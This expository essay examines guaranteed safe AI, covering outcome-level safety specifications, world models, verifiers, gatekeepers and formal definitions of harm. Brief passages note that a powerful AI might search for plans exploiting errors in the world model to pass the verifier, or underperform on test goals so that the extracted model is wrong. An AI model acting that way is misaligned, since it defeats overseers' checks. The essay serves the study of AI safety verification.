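# Why outcome-level AI safety specifications require rich world models

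## What an outcome-level safety specification is

An outcome-level safety specification is a requirement on what happens in the world as a result of an AI system's outputs, such as "no one is poisoned". An output-level specification restricts only what the system may output for a given input, such as "never command a dose above this limit". An engineer can check an output-level specification by examining the system alone, but checking an outcome-level one also requires working out how the world will respond to the outputs. A mathematical proof that the system meets an outcome-level specification therefore needs a mathematical description of the world's response, usually called a world model.

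Interest in such proofs comes largely from dissatisfaction with testing. Developers mostly judge an AI system's safety by giving it a fixed set of questions or asking skilled people to provoke the worst behaviour they can. These tests can show that a system is dangerous, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because users will try inputs that the testers did not. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes holding advanced AI to standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, with a quantitative guarantee of safety in place of a record of passed tests. It calls this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI, or GS AI. David Dalrymple also started a research programme on the idea at ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, and wrote the programme's founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (2024).

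### Outputs and outcomes

Take an invented case. A controller doses chlorine into a town's drinking water. It adds D milligrams of chlorine per second to water flowing at Q litres per second, so the concentration in the water is D/Q milligrams per litre. Here are two requirements one might place on it:

- Dose at most 400 mg/s.
- No household receives more than 4 mg/L.

The first requirement is output-level. An engineer can verify it by reading the controller's code, or enforce it by fitting a valve that cannot open far enough to exceed the limit. The second requirement is outcome-level, and the code alone is not enough to verify it. The concentration stays at or below 4 mg/L exactly when D ≤ 4Q, so the engineer also needs a value for the flow, Q. In a model where Q = 100 L/s, the dose limit is 400 mg/s and the two requirements agree. If the flow drops to 50 L/s at night, a dose of 400 mg/s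 produces 8 mg/L, twice the permitted concentration, even though the controller stays within its output limit.

Software engineers had a notation for this long before anyone applied it to AI. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separated the requirement R, which is a condition the customer wants to hold in the environment, from the specification S, which is a condition on the interface where machine and environment meet. Between them stands E, the facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The engineer's job is to show that

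E, S ⊢ R

or in words, that R follows from E and S together. In the water plant R is the 4 mg/L requirement, S is the 400 mg/s limit, and E includes the fact that Q = 100. (The vocabulary is a trap here. Jackson's "specification" is the output-level one, and what the GS AI literature calls a safety specification corresponds to the requirement R.)

Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the right floor, but the machine can only switch a motor and read sensors. It succeeds because, for example, the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A machine that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch short of the floor. With different brakes, the same program would still meet its specification but could stop the car between floors.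 Jackson attributed a class of real disasters to this kind of error, in which the hardware and software work as designed but the designers have reasoned wrongly about the environment. He added that installing the machine usually changes the environment, so E has to describe the world as it will be afterwards, which matters for any powerful system. Pamela Zave, who developed the framework with him, has called the environment "the only thing" where requirements are concerned.

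ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft, is an example with real neural networks. Its original design used a very large lookup table, which engineers compressed into 45 small networks. Those networks became a standard test case for people who verify neural networks. Most of them worked on output-level properties, such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn". *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) points out that proving such a property would not show that the aircraft miss each other, because that depends on how an aircraft moves after a command and on what the networks command next.

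So they added a model of the motion. It tracks the horizontal positions and velocities of two aircraft, eight numbers in all, and the time left until the two are at the same altitude. They then worked backwards from every state in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, looking for a path that begins with the aircraft safely out of range. Their assumptions favoured the system. Sensors were perfect, every command was carried out instantly, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back in.

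Testing would have been a poor substitute. When Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft were also closing vertically, only about seven ended in a near-collision. They did prove the system safe in a restricted case, where the aircraft fly at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and the controller rounds its inputs to a grid. The original system failed again at 964 feet per second. The proof applies only to the eight-number model, so it gives no assurance about an intruder that turns.

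### World model, specification, verifier and gatekeeper

Dalrymple writes in the ARIA document that conditions on inputs and outputs are enough to define some useful properties, such as adversarial robustness (roughly, that small malicious changes to an input do not alter the output), but not "any physical kind of safety". To prove that a system meets a requirement, one must first write the requirement down, and a requirement about the environment can only mention things that some model of the environment contains. The world model must therefore contain the variable "the concentration at each household" before anyone can write "at most 4 mg/L", and the laws connecting that variable to the dose before anyone can prove that the limit is met.

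GS AI has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the world may respond to the system's actions. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, or of how probable unacceptable effects are allowed to be. The verifier is a procedure that proves or bounds the extent to which the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The strongest result is a proof covering every input. If that isn't feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to such a bound as computation continues.

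A gatekeeper uses these three components to check an AI system's outputs before they affect the world, and it lets an output through only if the verifier approves it. In the ARIA plan, AI systems do most of the labour. Some help human experts write the world model and the specification. Others search for proofs and attach a certificate to each, with enough detail for a very simple program to confirm that the proof is correct. When verification fails, a backup controller takes over, which performs less well but has a stronger guarantee.

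This arrangement is appealing because nobody has to trust the AI system, or even understand it. If the certificate passes the proof checker, its conclusion follows from the world model, however opaque the network that found it. But the proof checker can't check whether the world model is accurate, for example whether the flow in the town's pipes really is 100 L/s. Dalrymple therefore wants teams of people to audit the models, which he describes as the "root of trust" for the whole certification.

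*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and notes that they "remain challenging to construct". In May 2026, the director of ARIA's programme, Nora Ammann, wrote in the second version of *Safeguarded AI* that she considered timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before. The programme moved £18 million from training AI systems to building verification tools, and it now begins with cybersecurity. Its researchers still intend to write specifications about outcomes, including limits on the probability of harm.

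### The formal definition

Dalrymple and colleagues define the scheme precisely in an appendix. They begin with three sets: A, the actions the system can take; S, the states the world can be in; and O, the observations the system can receive. In the water plant, an action is a dose, a state consists of the flow and the concentration reaching households, and an observation is a flow meter reading.

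The AI system itself appears as a policy:

π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A)

The asterisk stands for a sequence of any length, and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over actions. The policy takes the system's past observations and actions, plus its latest observation, and returns a probability for each possible next action. A fixed rule and a large neural network both fit this description. Π is the set of all policies.

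The world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

Given the present state and an action, a world model returns a set of probability distributions over the system's next observation and the world's next state. The set has one member if the modellers know the probabilities. Otherwise, they can include every distribution they cannot rule out. P(X) is the set of all subsets of X, and M is the set of all world models.

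The safety specification is a function

ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]

which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy with a model. The definition leaves open what the number measures. A natural choice is the highest probability of a violation that the model allows. Since the model is one of the two arguments, the same policy can get a good number under one model and a terrible one under another.

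Last comes the verifier, an algorithm

V<sub>ψ</sub> : Π × M → P([0, 1])

that computes or estimates ψ(π, m). It returns a set of numbers because the exact value may be too expensive to find, and "somewhere between 0 and 0.002" may be all that anyone needs. A guaranteed safe AI system is then the package ⟨π, m, ψ, V<sub>ψ</sub>⟩, on condition that the verifier's answer lies within some permissible set. Somebody has to choose that set. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society's view of acceptable risk should determine it, ideally after collective deliberation.

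In the chlorine controller example, suppose that a pump failure halves the flow from 100 to 50 L/s, and that the engineers know only that the chance of a failure on a given day is at most 1%. Their world model contains one distribution for every failure probability from 0 to 0.01. Let ψ be the highest probability, across all these distributions, that some household receives water with more than 4 mg/L of chlorine during the day.

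| Policy | Concentration at full flow | Concentration after a failure | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dose 400 mg/s | 4 mg/L | 8 mg/L | 0.01 |
| Always dose 200 mg/s | 2 mg/L | 4 mg/L | 0 |
| Read the meter and dose 4Q | 4 mg/L | 4 mg/L | 0 |

If the town tolerates a daily risk of one in a thousand, the permissible set runs from 0 to 0.001. The gatekeeper blocks the first policy and admits the other two, even though the first never exceeds the output-level limit of 400 mg/s. The zero in the last row also assumes that the meter is exact and responds at once, which is a claim about the world and therefore belongs in m.

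### What the model has to include

A bad model would make all of this easy to satisfy, so Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification. Where feasible, it should also err on the side of including too much, so that it covers everything the real system can do and usually more.

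Suppose the engineers model the flow correctly, at a steady 100 L/s, but forget a second dosing station downstream that adds another 1 mg/L. The true limit on the controller is then 300 mg/s. The verifier approves 400 mg/s with a valid proof, and households receive water at 5 mg/L. More computation could not expose the mistake, because the verifier uses only the policy and the model, and neither includes the second station.

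The world model need not be "complete" to meet this condition. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. It can leave out most properties of the world, and its predictions need not be precise. The engineers at the water plant can ignore the price of chlorine and the colour of the pump house, but not the second dosing station, because the specification determines which effects are relevant and so how large the model has to be.

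A limit of 4 mg/L in one town's pipes makes few things relevant. Replace it with "no one falls ill from the water" and the list grows at once. The policy that always doses 200 mg/s looked faultless a moment ago, but on ordinary days it halves the chlorine, and now the model needs the germs that a weaker dose might leave alive, as well as the health of the people who drink them. Dalrymple and colleagues give a harder example themselves, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They concede that a robust version of this requirement would need "a very detailed world model", since whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on all sorts of facts about the person and the circumstances. (Nor is it clear what should count as harm, which is a difficulty of its own.)

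The specification that GS AI's advocates care about most, "no catastrophe", is wider still. It isn't limited to a particular pipe, chemical or route to harm, and a capable AI system's outputs can affect the world through anyone who reads them or any machine that runs them. The dispute is over whether modelling some manageable part of the world is enough, or whether almost anything might turn out to be relevant.

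## The case that ruling out catastrophe needs a model of almost everything

Critics of outcome-level guarantees mostly accept that a verifier could do its job. Their quarrel is with the world model, and in its strongest form the argument has four premises:

1. A capable AI system's outputs could lead to catastrophe by a great many causal routes.
2. A proof that the outputs will not cause catastrophe has to cover all of these routes.
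3. Many of the routes run through people, economies and living organisms.
4. Nobody has formal models of people, economies or living organisms that are good enough to show that such a route is closed.

It follows that nobody can at present prove that such a system will not cause a catastrophe.

The world model has to include every route to catastrophe, because if it omits one, the proof goes through as though that route did not exist. This is how the forgotten dosing station at the water plant led to a valid proof and an excessive dose. The model only has to predict the quantities that the specification mentions, and for "no catastrophe" that could be a single number, such as how many people are alive. But to predict whether that number will collapse, the model needs to include everything that might make it collapse, even things that affect it only through a long chain of other causes.

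The difficulty arises even in software, where every part of the environment has an exact description. Suppose a program sends ordinary requests to other computers on the internet. Its authors can prove that it never writes outside its own memory by looking at the program alone. To prove that its requests never set off an undiscovered bug in somebody else's database, they would need the code of that database, and of every other system that the requests might reach. (A program that sends no requests is easy to prove harmless, but it isn't much use.)

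### What engineers can prove today

Whether good enough models exist is an empirical question. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that they do not and will not soon. His argument starts with the point that mathematical proofs are about systems of symbols. Applying a proof to a physical machine requires assuming that the symbols match the machine, which the proof itself does not prove.

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that the lander's software would not fail because of flaws in its own design. The guarantee did not cover the descent, or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the software. Dickson puts the historical failure rate of Mars missions at about 50% and attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to programming and software. On those figures,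 perfect software would only lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. The example shows that the proof fell far short of guaranteeing a safe landing, but not that such a guarantee was impossible, since the engineers weren't attempting one.

Self-driving cars are a better test, because a proof about outcomes would be very valuable to their makers. Dickson reports that engineers use formal methods to check properties of the cars' onboard models, but that no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. He infers that if such proofs were remotely practical, examples would already be easy to find. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that formal verification takes a lot of highly specialised labour, which AI may soon supply. That would help if labour is what is missing, but they also say that the world model for a self-driving car would have to include the car's other components, everyone else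 on the road and how they behave, the weather, and people's preferences and objectives. Some of this may change in response to the cars themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues mention, as a limit on road testing, that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, which would also make a model of traffic out of date.

For the most serious threats, Dickson thinks the modelling is hopeless in the near term. To predict how a new virus will affect a person, he argues, one would have to simulate the virus and the body together over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need to start from the body's actual condition, and the data for that is missing too. Scientists at Google finished mapping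 about one-millionth of a human brain in 2024, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of one person's whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

These numbers are less decisive than they look. A model can describe a body accurately without reproducing every cell, just as the engineers at the water plant don't need to track individual chlorine atoms. How much detail a proof needs depends on the specification. Defenders of GS AI complain that Dickson sets them a much harder task than they set themselves, and the case they argue about most is DNA screening.

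Dickson's chatbot example is more convincing. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation. The recipient might post it on social media, use it in a political speech, or email it to someone on the other side of the world, so the developer can't tell which minds to model. A less detailed model doesn't solve this problem, because the developer has to know whom to model before deciding how much detail to include.

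Good physical theories don't help much either. Dickson says that physics, like chemistry and biology, lacks a complete set of symbolic rules. Dalrymple and colleagues think there is good reason to believe that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and they describe a very ambitious version of GS AI in which every world model is a provably faithful simplification of physical law. They say the main obstacle is the "immense computational complexity" of producing and verifying such models. Physical law governs what happens after a chatbot's answer goes into a political speech, but no computer could calculate the consequences from physical law.

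### Moving the problem into the model

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple, writing as davidad, proposed building a detailed world model. He now describes the plan as largely outdated. Kolly and Segerie, whose explanation of the plan Dalrymple proofread, liken the model to a combination of Google Earth and two video games. AI systems would write it by drawing together human scientific knowledge, and people would check it line by line. The plan rests on what Kolly and Segerie call the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that people can build a simulation precise enough that an AI system that behaves properly inside it will also behave properly in the real world, and efficient enough to train an AI system in. Dalrymple expected the project to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

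Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that the model might need a large portion of all human knowledge, much of which is not in a form that a computer can use. They also found it unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to simulate. They suggest simplifying it by including chemistry only where there is a chemistry experiment. They also suggest omitting advanced physics altogether, because an AI system that passed verification would be too cautious to interfere with a particle accelerator. But somebody still has to decide where the detail matters, and for an unfamiliar plan that requires a prediction about the world.

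One reader of the plan asked whether a world model that could protect a user's own computer would have to include every undiscovered security flaw in that computer. Another proposed running a robot factory with AI and proving that it was safe, arguing that AI systems would have to do at least this much to be useful. That reader thought it quite implausible that the method could do it.

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, argued more generally that proving a system safe relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". People who do this still have to convince others that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent that time on threat modelling, which means naming their worries and arguing directly over whether each would be a problem. He does like formal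 verification and wants it among the methods that people pursue.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that this kind of criticism applies to every approach, because any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong. They argue that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, then presumably nothing can ensure it.

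The point about explicitness seems right and fairly answers Hatfield-Dodds. A mistaken assumption about the flow of water is easier to spot in a written model than among the weights of a neural network. Threat modelling also shares the weakness he complains of, since it will miss any danger that nobody thought of. But the last step of the reply is too quick, because approaches to safety differ in how much they promise as well as in how much they assume. Threat modelling doesn't produce a number that looks like a guarantee, so a gap in it doesn't falsify anything.

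Imperfect models can still make bridges safer. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But engineers know the later rate because they could count bridges, and nobody can calibrate a model of global catastrophe that way.

Dalrymple and colleagues also say that a world model should include uncertainty about itself, and they give a simple formula. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will then meet it in reality with probability at least

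(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

With one step per hour for a year, n = 8,760. If ε is one in ten thousand, the formula guarantees only about a 42% probability of safety. To guarantee 99.9%, ε has to be below about one in 8.8 million. Nobody knows how to establish such a small ε for an economy. ε may also change once a powerful AI system is searching for plans that the verifier will approve, because one way to find such a plan is to exploit a mistake in the model.

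### What capable agents must know

The most precise results on how much of the world a system must model are about AI systems that perform well, not about specifications. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision to maximise some utility. They describe its environment with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables cause which, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. They then imagine changing the environment, for example by fixing a variable or shifting it by a constant, and telling the agent what has changed. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

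Richens and Everitt prove that if the regret is zero after every such change and every random mixture of changes, then for almost all decision problems of this kind, the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the entire network of variables that influence the utility. The method is to vary the mixture until the agent switches decisions, then work out the probabilities from the switching points. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must already have a good idea of how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

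Now let the utility be 1 if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is one. The variables that influence the utility are then all the causes of catastrophe, and this begins to sound like the critics' argument with a proof attached. But the theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment on which its utility depends. That fits a forecaster, and not a system whose actions might cause the catastrophe. (Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such systems, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.)

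A more basic difference is that low regret means doing nearly as well as possible, whereas a safety specification only requires that certain things do not happen. A controller at the water plant that never adds any chlorine will never push the concentration above 4 mg/L, and the engineers can prove this without knowing the flow. If the controller must also keep the concentration as close to 4 mg/L as it can, somebody has to know the flow. Richens and Everitt's other main assumption, that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, fails wherever doing nothing is always safe. Their result still supports the claim that a system that must be both safe and useful in changing conditions needs a good model of whatever affects its safety and usefulness.

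Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow the agent's actions to change the world. Their world has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state has some fixed probability P of leading to each possible next state. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and it achieves every goal with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then one can recover from its behaviour an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

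|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The recovery works rather like offering bets. The agent gets a goal that it can achieve either by having a certain transition happen at most k times in a series of attempts or by having it happen more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches from one option to the other indicates how likely the transition is.

Longer goals require a more accurate model, but not one that is equally accurate about everything. With n = 5,001 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.01 for a transition that happens half the time. For one that happens once in 10,000 attempts, the bound is about 0.0002, which is twice the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would satisfy it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn some of the rare transitions. Those transitions may matter most in a proof about catastrophe.

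Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and whose regret is low only on average. The guarantee then covers only the average error. In a world with 20 states and five actions, there are 2,000 transition probabilities, and a model with an average error of 0.001 could be perfect except for one action in one state, where it predicts the wrong destination with certainty. When the agent sees only part of the world, low regret no longer implies that one can recover the transition probabilities at all. Some definitions of harm also depend on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion, which even perfect transition probabilities would not generally determine. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can establish that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test. An AI system that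 has only done ordinary work may not need an accurate picture of how that work could end in disaster.

### If a dangerous AI can predict the world

Richens and colleagues conclude that people could extract the world model they need from any sufficiently capable agent, which is encouraging for safety. Dalrymple and colleagues had already made a similar argument informally. They note that many of the most worrying scenarios for losing control of AI involve a system that can devise complicated plans and carry them out very reliably. If AI systems can be that dangerous, it is reasonable to assume that accurate enough world models are possible.

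This argument works best for plans that are reliable. A plan with a one in ten chance of killing millions is already a catastrophic risk, but its existence would not show that anyone can predict the world well. Even a reliable plan may take little foresight if the system can watch what happens and adjust. A system looking for a harmful plan can also pick whichever route is easiest to predict, such as a poison it knows is lethal, while a proof of safety has to cover the unpredictable routes too.

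The asymmetry is less severe for a gatekeeper, which doesn't have to classify every possible plan correctly. It can block any plan whose effects the model can't predict and let through a few plans with simple effects. For each plan it lets through, though, the verifier still has to establish that no catastrophe follows by any route.

### A model that people can read

Even if the hopeful argument succeeds, and a capable AI system does contain a model that predicts where its plans lead, the gatekeeper needs a model that people can check. A model can predict accurately without helping people understand what it predicts. Richens and Everitt mention AlphaFold, an AI system that accurately predicts how proteins fold but that, according to one evaluation, did not improve understanding of the underlying biochemistry.

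They still say that one can always extract an "interpretable causal model" from a sufficiently capable and robust controller. How interpretable it would be depends on the case. The theorem about general agents yields a table of transition probabilities, and whoever extracts the table must already know what the states are. The table for the world with 20 states has 2,000 entries. A town described by just 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible states, so its table would have about a billion billion entries for a single action. A causal diagram can be far more compact if each variable has few direct causes and people have concepts for the variables. The extraction also assumes that the agent performs competently on the goals used to test it. If it underperforms on some of them, for whatever reason, the parts of the model inferred from those goals may be wrong.

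Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide, with black-box simulators near the bottom and models that experts have fully audited well above them. But they concede a good deal to the critics, whose case rests on human users, the world economy and sensitive ecosystems. For AI systems that deal directly with these, they say that it may not be possible to write a sufficiently accurate model by hand, and that machine learning would have to produce it. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

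Dalrymple and colleagues are optimistic because the rules of a domain can be much simpler than skill in it. The rules of chess are less complex than a policy for playing chess well, so a readable world model may be easier to make than a readable AI system. This is plausible for chess, because people invented its rules and could keep them short. It is much less clear that the rules by which a rumour spreads through a country are simpler than the skill of spreading one. Dalrymple and colleagues call this an empirical question whose answer may differ between domains.

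The mathematics can also be a barrier. The open agency plan relied on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when one cannot put a single probability on each possibility. Kolly and Segerie report that Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory, claimed only three people in the world fully understood it. Biologists and economists would have had to check their parts of the world model in infra-Bayesian form, although Kolly and Segerie hoped better software could spare them most of the mathematics.

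## The case that harm cannot be defined in a checkable way

Even if somebody overcomes these difficulties and builds a world model that predicts every event correctly, in terms that anyone can read, the verifier still needs a safety specification, so somebody has to decide which of the predicted events are harmful. The critics' second argument is that nobody can check this decision the way one can check a model. If the engineers at the water plant use the wrong value for the flow, a meter will eventually expose the mistake, but it can't expose a wrong definition of harm, because the same readings are compatible with any definition. People may object to the results, but then they are relying on their own sense of what harm is, which the definition was supposed to capture.

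For a narrow task, engineers can avoid defining harm by specifying a limit such as "at most 4 mg/L". But Dalrymple and colleagues say that general-purpose AI assistants may need specifications with a broad definition of harm, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Ben Bradley called the concept a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with more coherent ones. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) respond to Bradley with a formal definition. They point out that there is a practical need for one, since the proposal for the European Union's AI Act used the words "harm" and "harmful" more than 25 times.

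### Harm as a comparison

On the most widely accepted account, an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. Two stories about Batman are counterexamples. In one, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. In the other, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed Robin.

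Beckers and colleagues deal with both stories by using a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each that fixes its value given its causes. They add an outcome variable O, a utility u(O) between 0 and 1 for how good each outcome is for the person, and a default utility d, the level below which an outcome can be a harm. An action x with outcome o then harms the person if two conditions hold:

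- u(o) < d.
- For some alternative action x′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than a better outcome o′.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here. If replacing x with x′ in the equations, while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, changes the outcome to o′, then x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′. In the first story, the cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him.

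Whether Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs depends on the default. If Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, the default is having none, and Batman did no harm. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received a new set every season, the default plausibly includes the clubs, and keeping them is a harm. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tipping: a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The equations and utilities can be identical in the two countries, with only the default differing. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default. They regard this flexibility as a strength because it helps identify what people are disagreeing about.

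Their example of a self-driving car shows that the list of alternatives matters too. The car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, but its designers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence and injures the driver, Bob. The utilities are 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for hitting the vehicle, and the default is no injury. If the car's only options were the fence and doing nothing, it harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob replies that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. A verifier can compute either answer, but it can't determine which options to include.

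### Measuring harm against a default action

A limit on risk also needs a number. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define one by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action, written ā. (Jonathan Richens later worked on the theorems about capable agents and world models.) Suppose the system took action a and the outcome was y. If utility U depends only on the outcome, the harm is

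h(a, y) = Σ<sub>y*</sub> P(Y<sub>ā</sub> = y* | a, y) · max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

Here Y<sub>ā</sub> is the outcome that the default action would have produced on the same occasion. The harm is the average loss in utility compared with each possible value y*, weighted by how likely y* is given what actually happened. If y* would have been worse, the loss counts as zero, so a benefit to one person can't cancel harm to another. Averaging the harm over the outcomes that action a might produce gives its expected harm.

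Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are equal. To find the harm, Richens and colleagues give each patient three independent traits: a 50% chance of being robust enough to recover untreated, a 40% chance of resisting treatment 1, and a 20% chance of being allergic to treatment 2. For every 100 patients, this gives:

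| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive, and would have survived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Survive only because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die only because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |

If survival has utility 1, death has utility 0, and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for treatment 2. Treatment 2 also has the larger expected benefit, 0.4 against 0.3. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 for both, which equals each treatment's improvement on the untreated survival rate. An AI system that only maximises survival would rank them equally, whereas Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

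The ranking depends on the default. Using the same three traits, one can work out the harm for other comparisons:

| Each patient's outcome compared with | Harm from treatment 1 | Harm from treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 16% | 0% |
| Whichever option would have been best for that patient | 16% | 16% |

If treatment 2 is the hospital's standard care, treatment 1 becomes the harmful one. This comparison resembles a later, quantitative definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues. Richens and colleagues criticise that definition for attributing harm to treatment 1 even though it leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would.

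The two groups have argued over cases like this. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a drug that causes a rare allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, Richens's formula gives zero harm, because it compares the action with itself. Richens and colleagues reply that the default there should be no treatment. They offer a counterexample in which an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer harmed the soldier even though the soldier would have died either way, because the definition allows one to hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired.

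Neither group claims that its formula determines the point of comparison. Richens and colleagues say that a question about harm is incomplete until somebody supplies the default action, just as a question about whether a drug is effective is incomplete without something to compare it with. This seems right, and it concedes much of the critics' argument. A proof can establish that harm relative to a given default is below a limit, but the choice of default is still open to argument.

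### The comparison with doing nothing

In the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple judges harm against what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. His example specification is an upper bound on the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would otherwise have been unharmed. The modellers define a condition such as "injured" in the language of the world model, and the specification language lets them describe what would have happened if the AI had acted differently.

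Harm is hard to specify without some comparison of this kind. Richens and colleagues describe Alice, who has invested $80 and expects a return that is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can cancel the investment and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. Suppose a specification limits the probability of a negative return to 10%. That probability is about 16% if the assistant does nothing and about 14% if it makes the trade. A gatekeeper enforcing the limit would block the trade, which can only help Alice, and allow the cancellation, which leaves her worse off about 58% of the time. Comparing each action with doing nothing reverses both decisions.

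The wording of the ARIA specification leaves some choices open. Treatment 2 kills 10% of all patients through its own effects, but 20% of those who would have survived untreated. A 15% limit therefore allows the treatment if the rate is measured over all patients, and forbids it if the rate is measured only over those who would have survived. Somebody also has to decide what counts as doing nothing for a system that is already in charge. If a self-driving car's controller does nothing at high speed, the car crashes, so almost anything else it does to its passenger looks harmless by comparison. At the water plant, a controller that never adds chlorine satisfies the specification even if the whole town falls ill, because the town would also have fallen ill had the controller done nothing. A separate requirement that the system perform its task could catch this failure, and the ARIA plan does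 include specifications of task success.

Batman's cannonball causes trouble here as well. If a saboteur is going to poison the town tomorrow, a controller that poisons it today leaves people hardly worse off than if it had done nothing. Richens and colleagues can handle such cases with a version of their definition that follows only some causal paths. This version holds the saboteur's behaviour fixed at what actually happened, which is that the saboteur did not poison the town because the controller already had. But someone has to choose the paths. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who steals $1 from Bob and so prevents another thief from stealing $2, and a bystander who shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. The causal equations are the same in both stories. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, while many would say that the bystander did not, and Richens and colleagues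 get these answers by including different paths in each case.

### Answers about events that never happen

All these definitions need more from the world model than accurate predictions. A patient can't both take a treatment and go without it, so nobody can observe both of the outcomes that the comparison requires. A randomised trial measures the survival rate in each group but, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, it doesn't show how each patient would have fared in the other group. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a critique with almost the same title as the paper by Richens and colleagues, makes the same point and notes that trials can still provide bounds.

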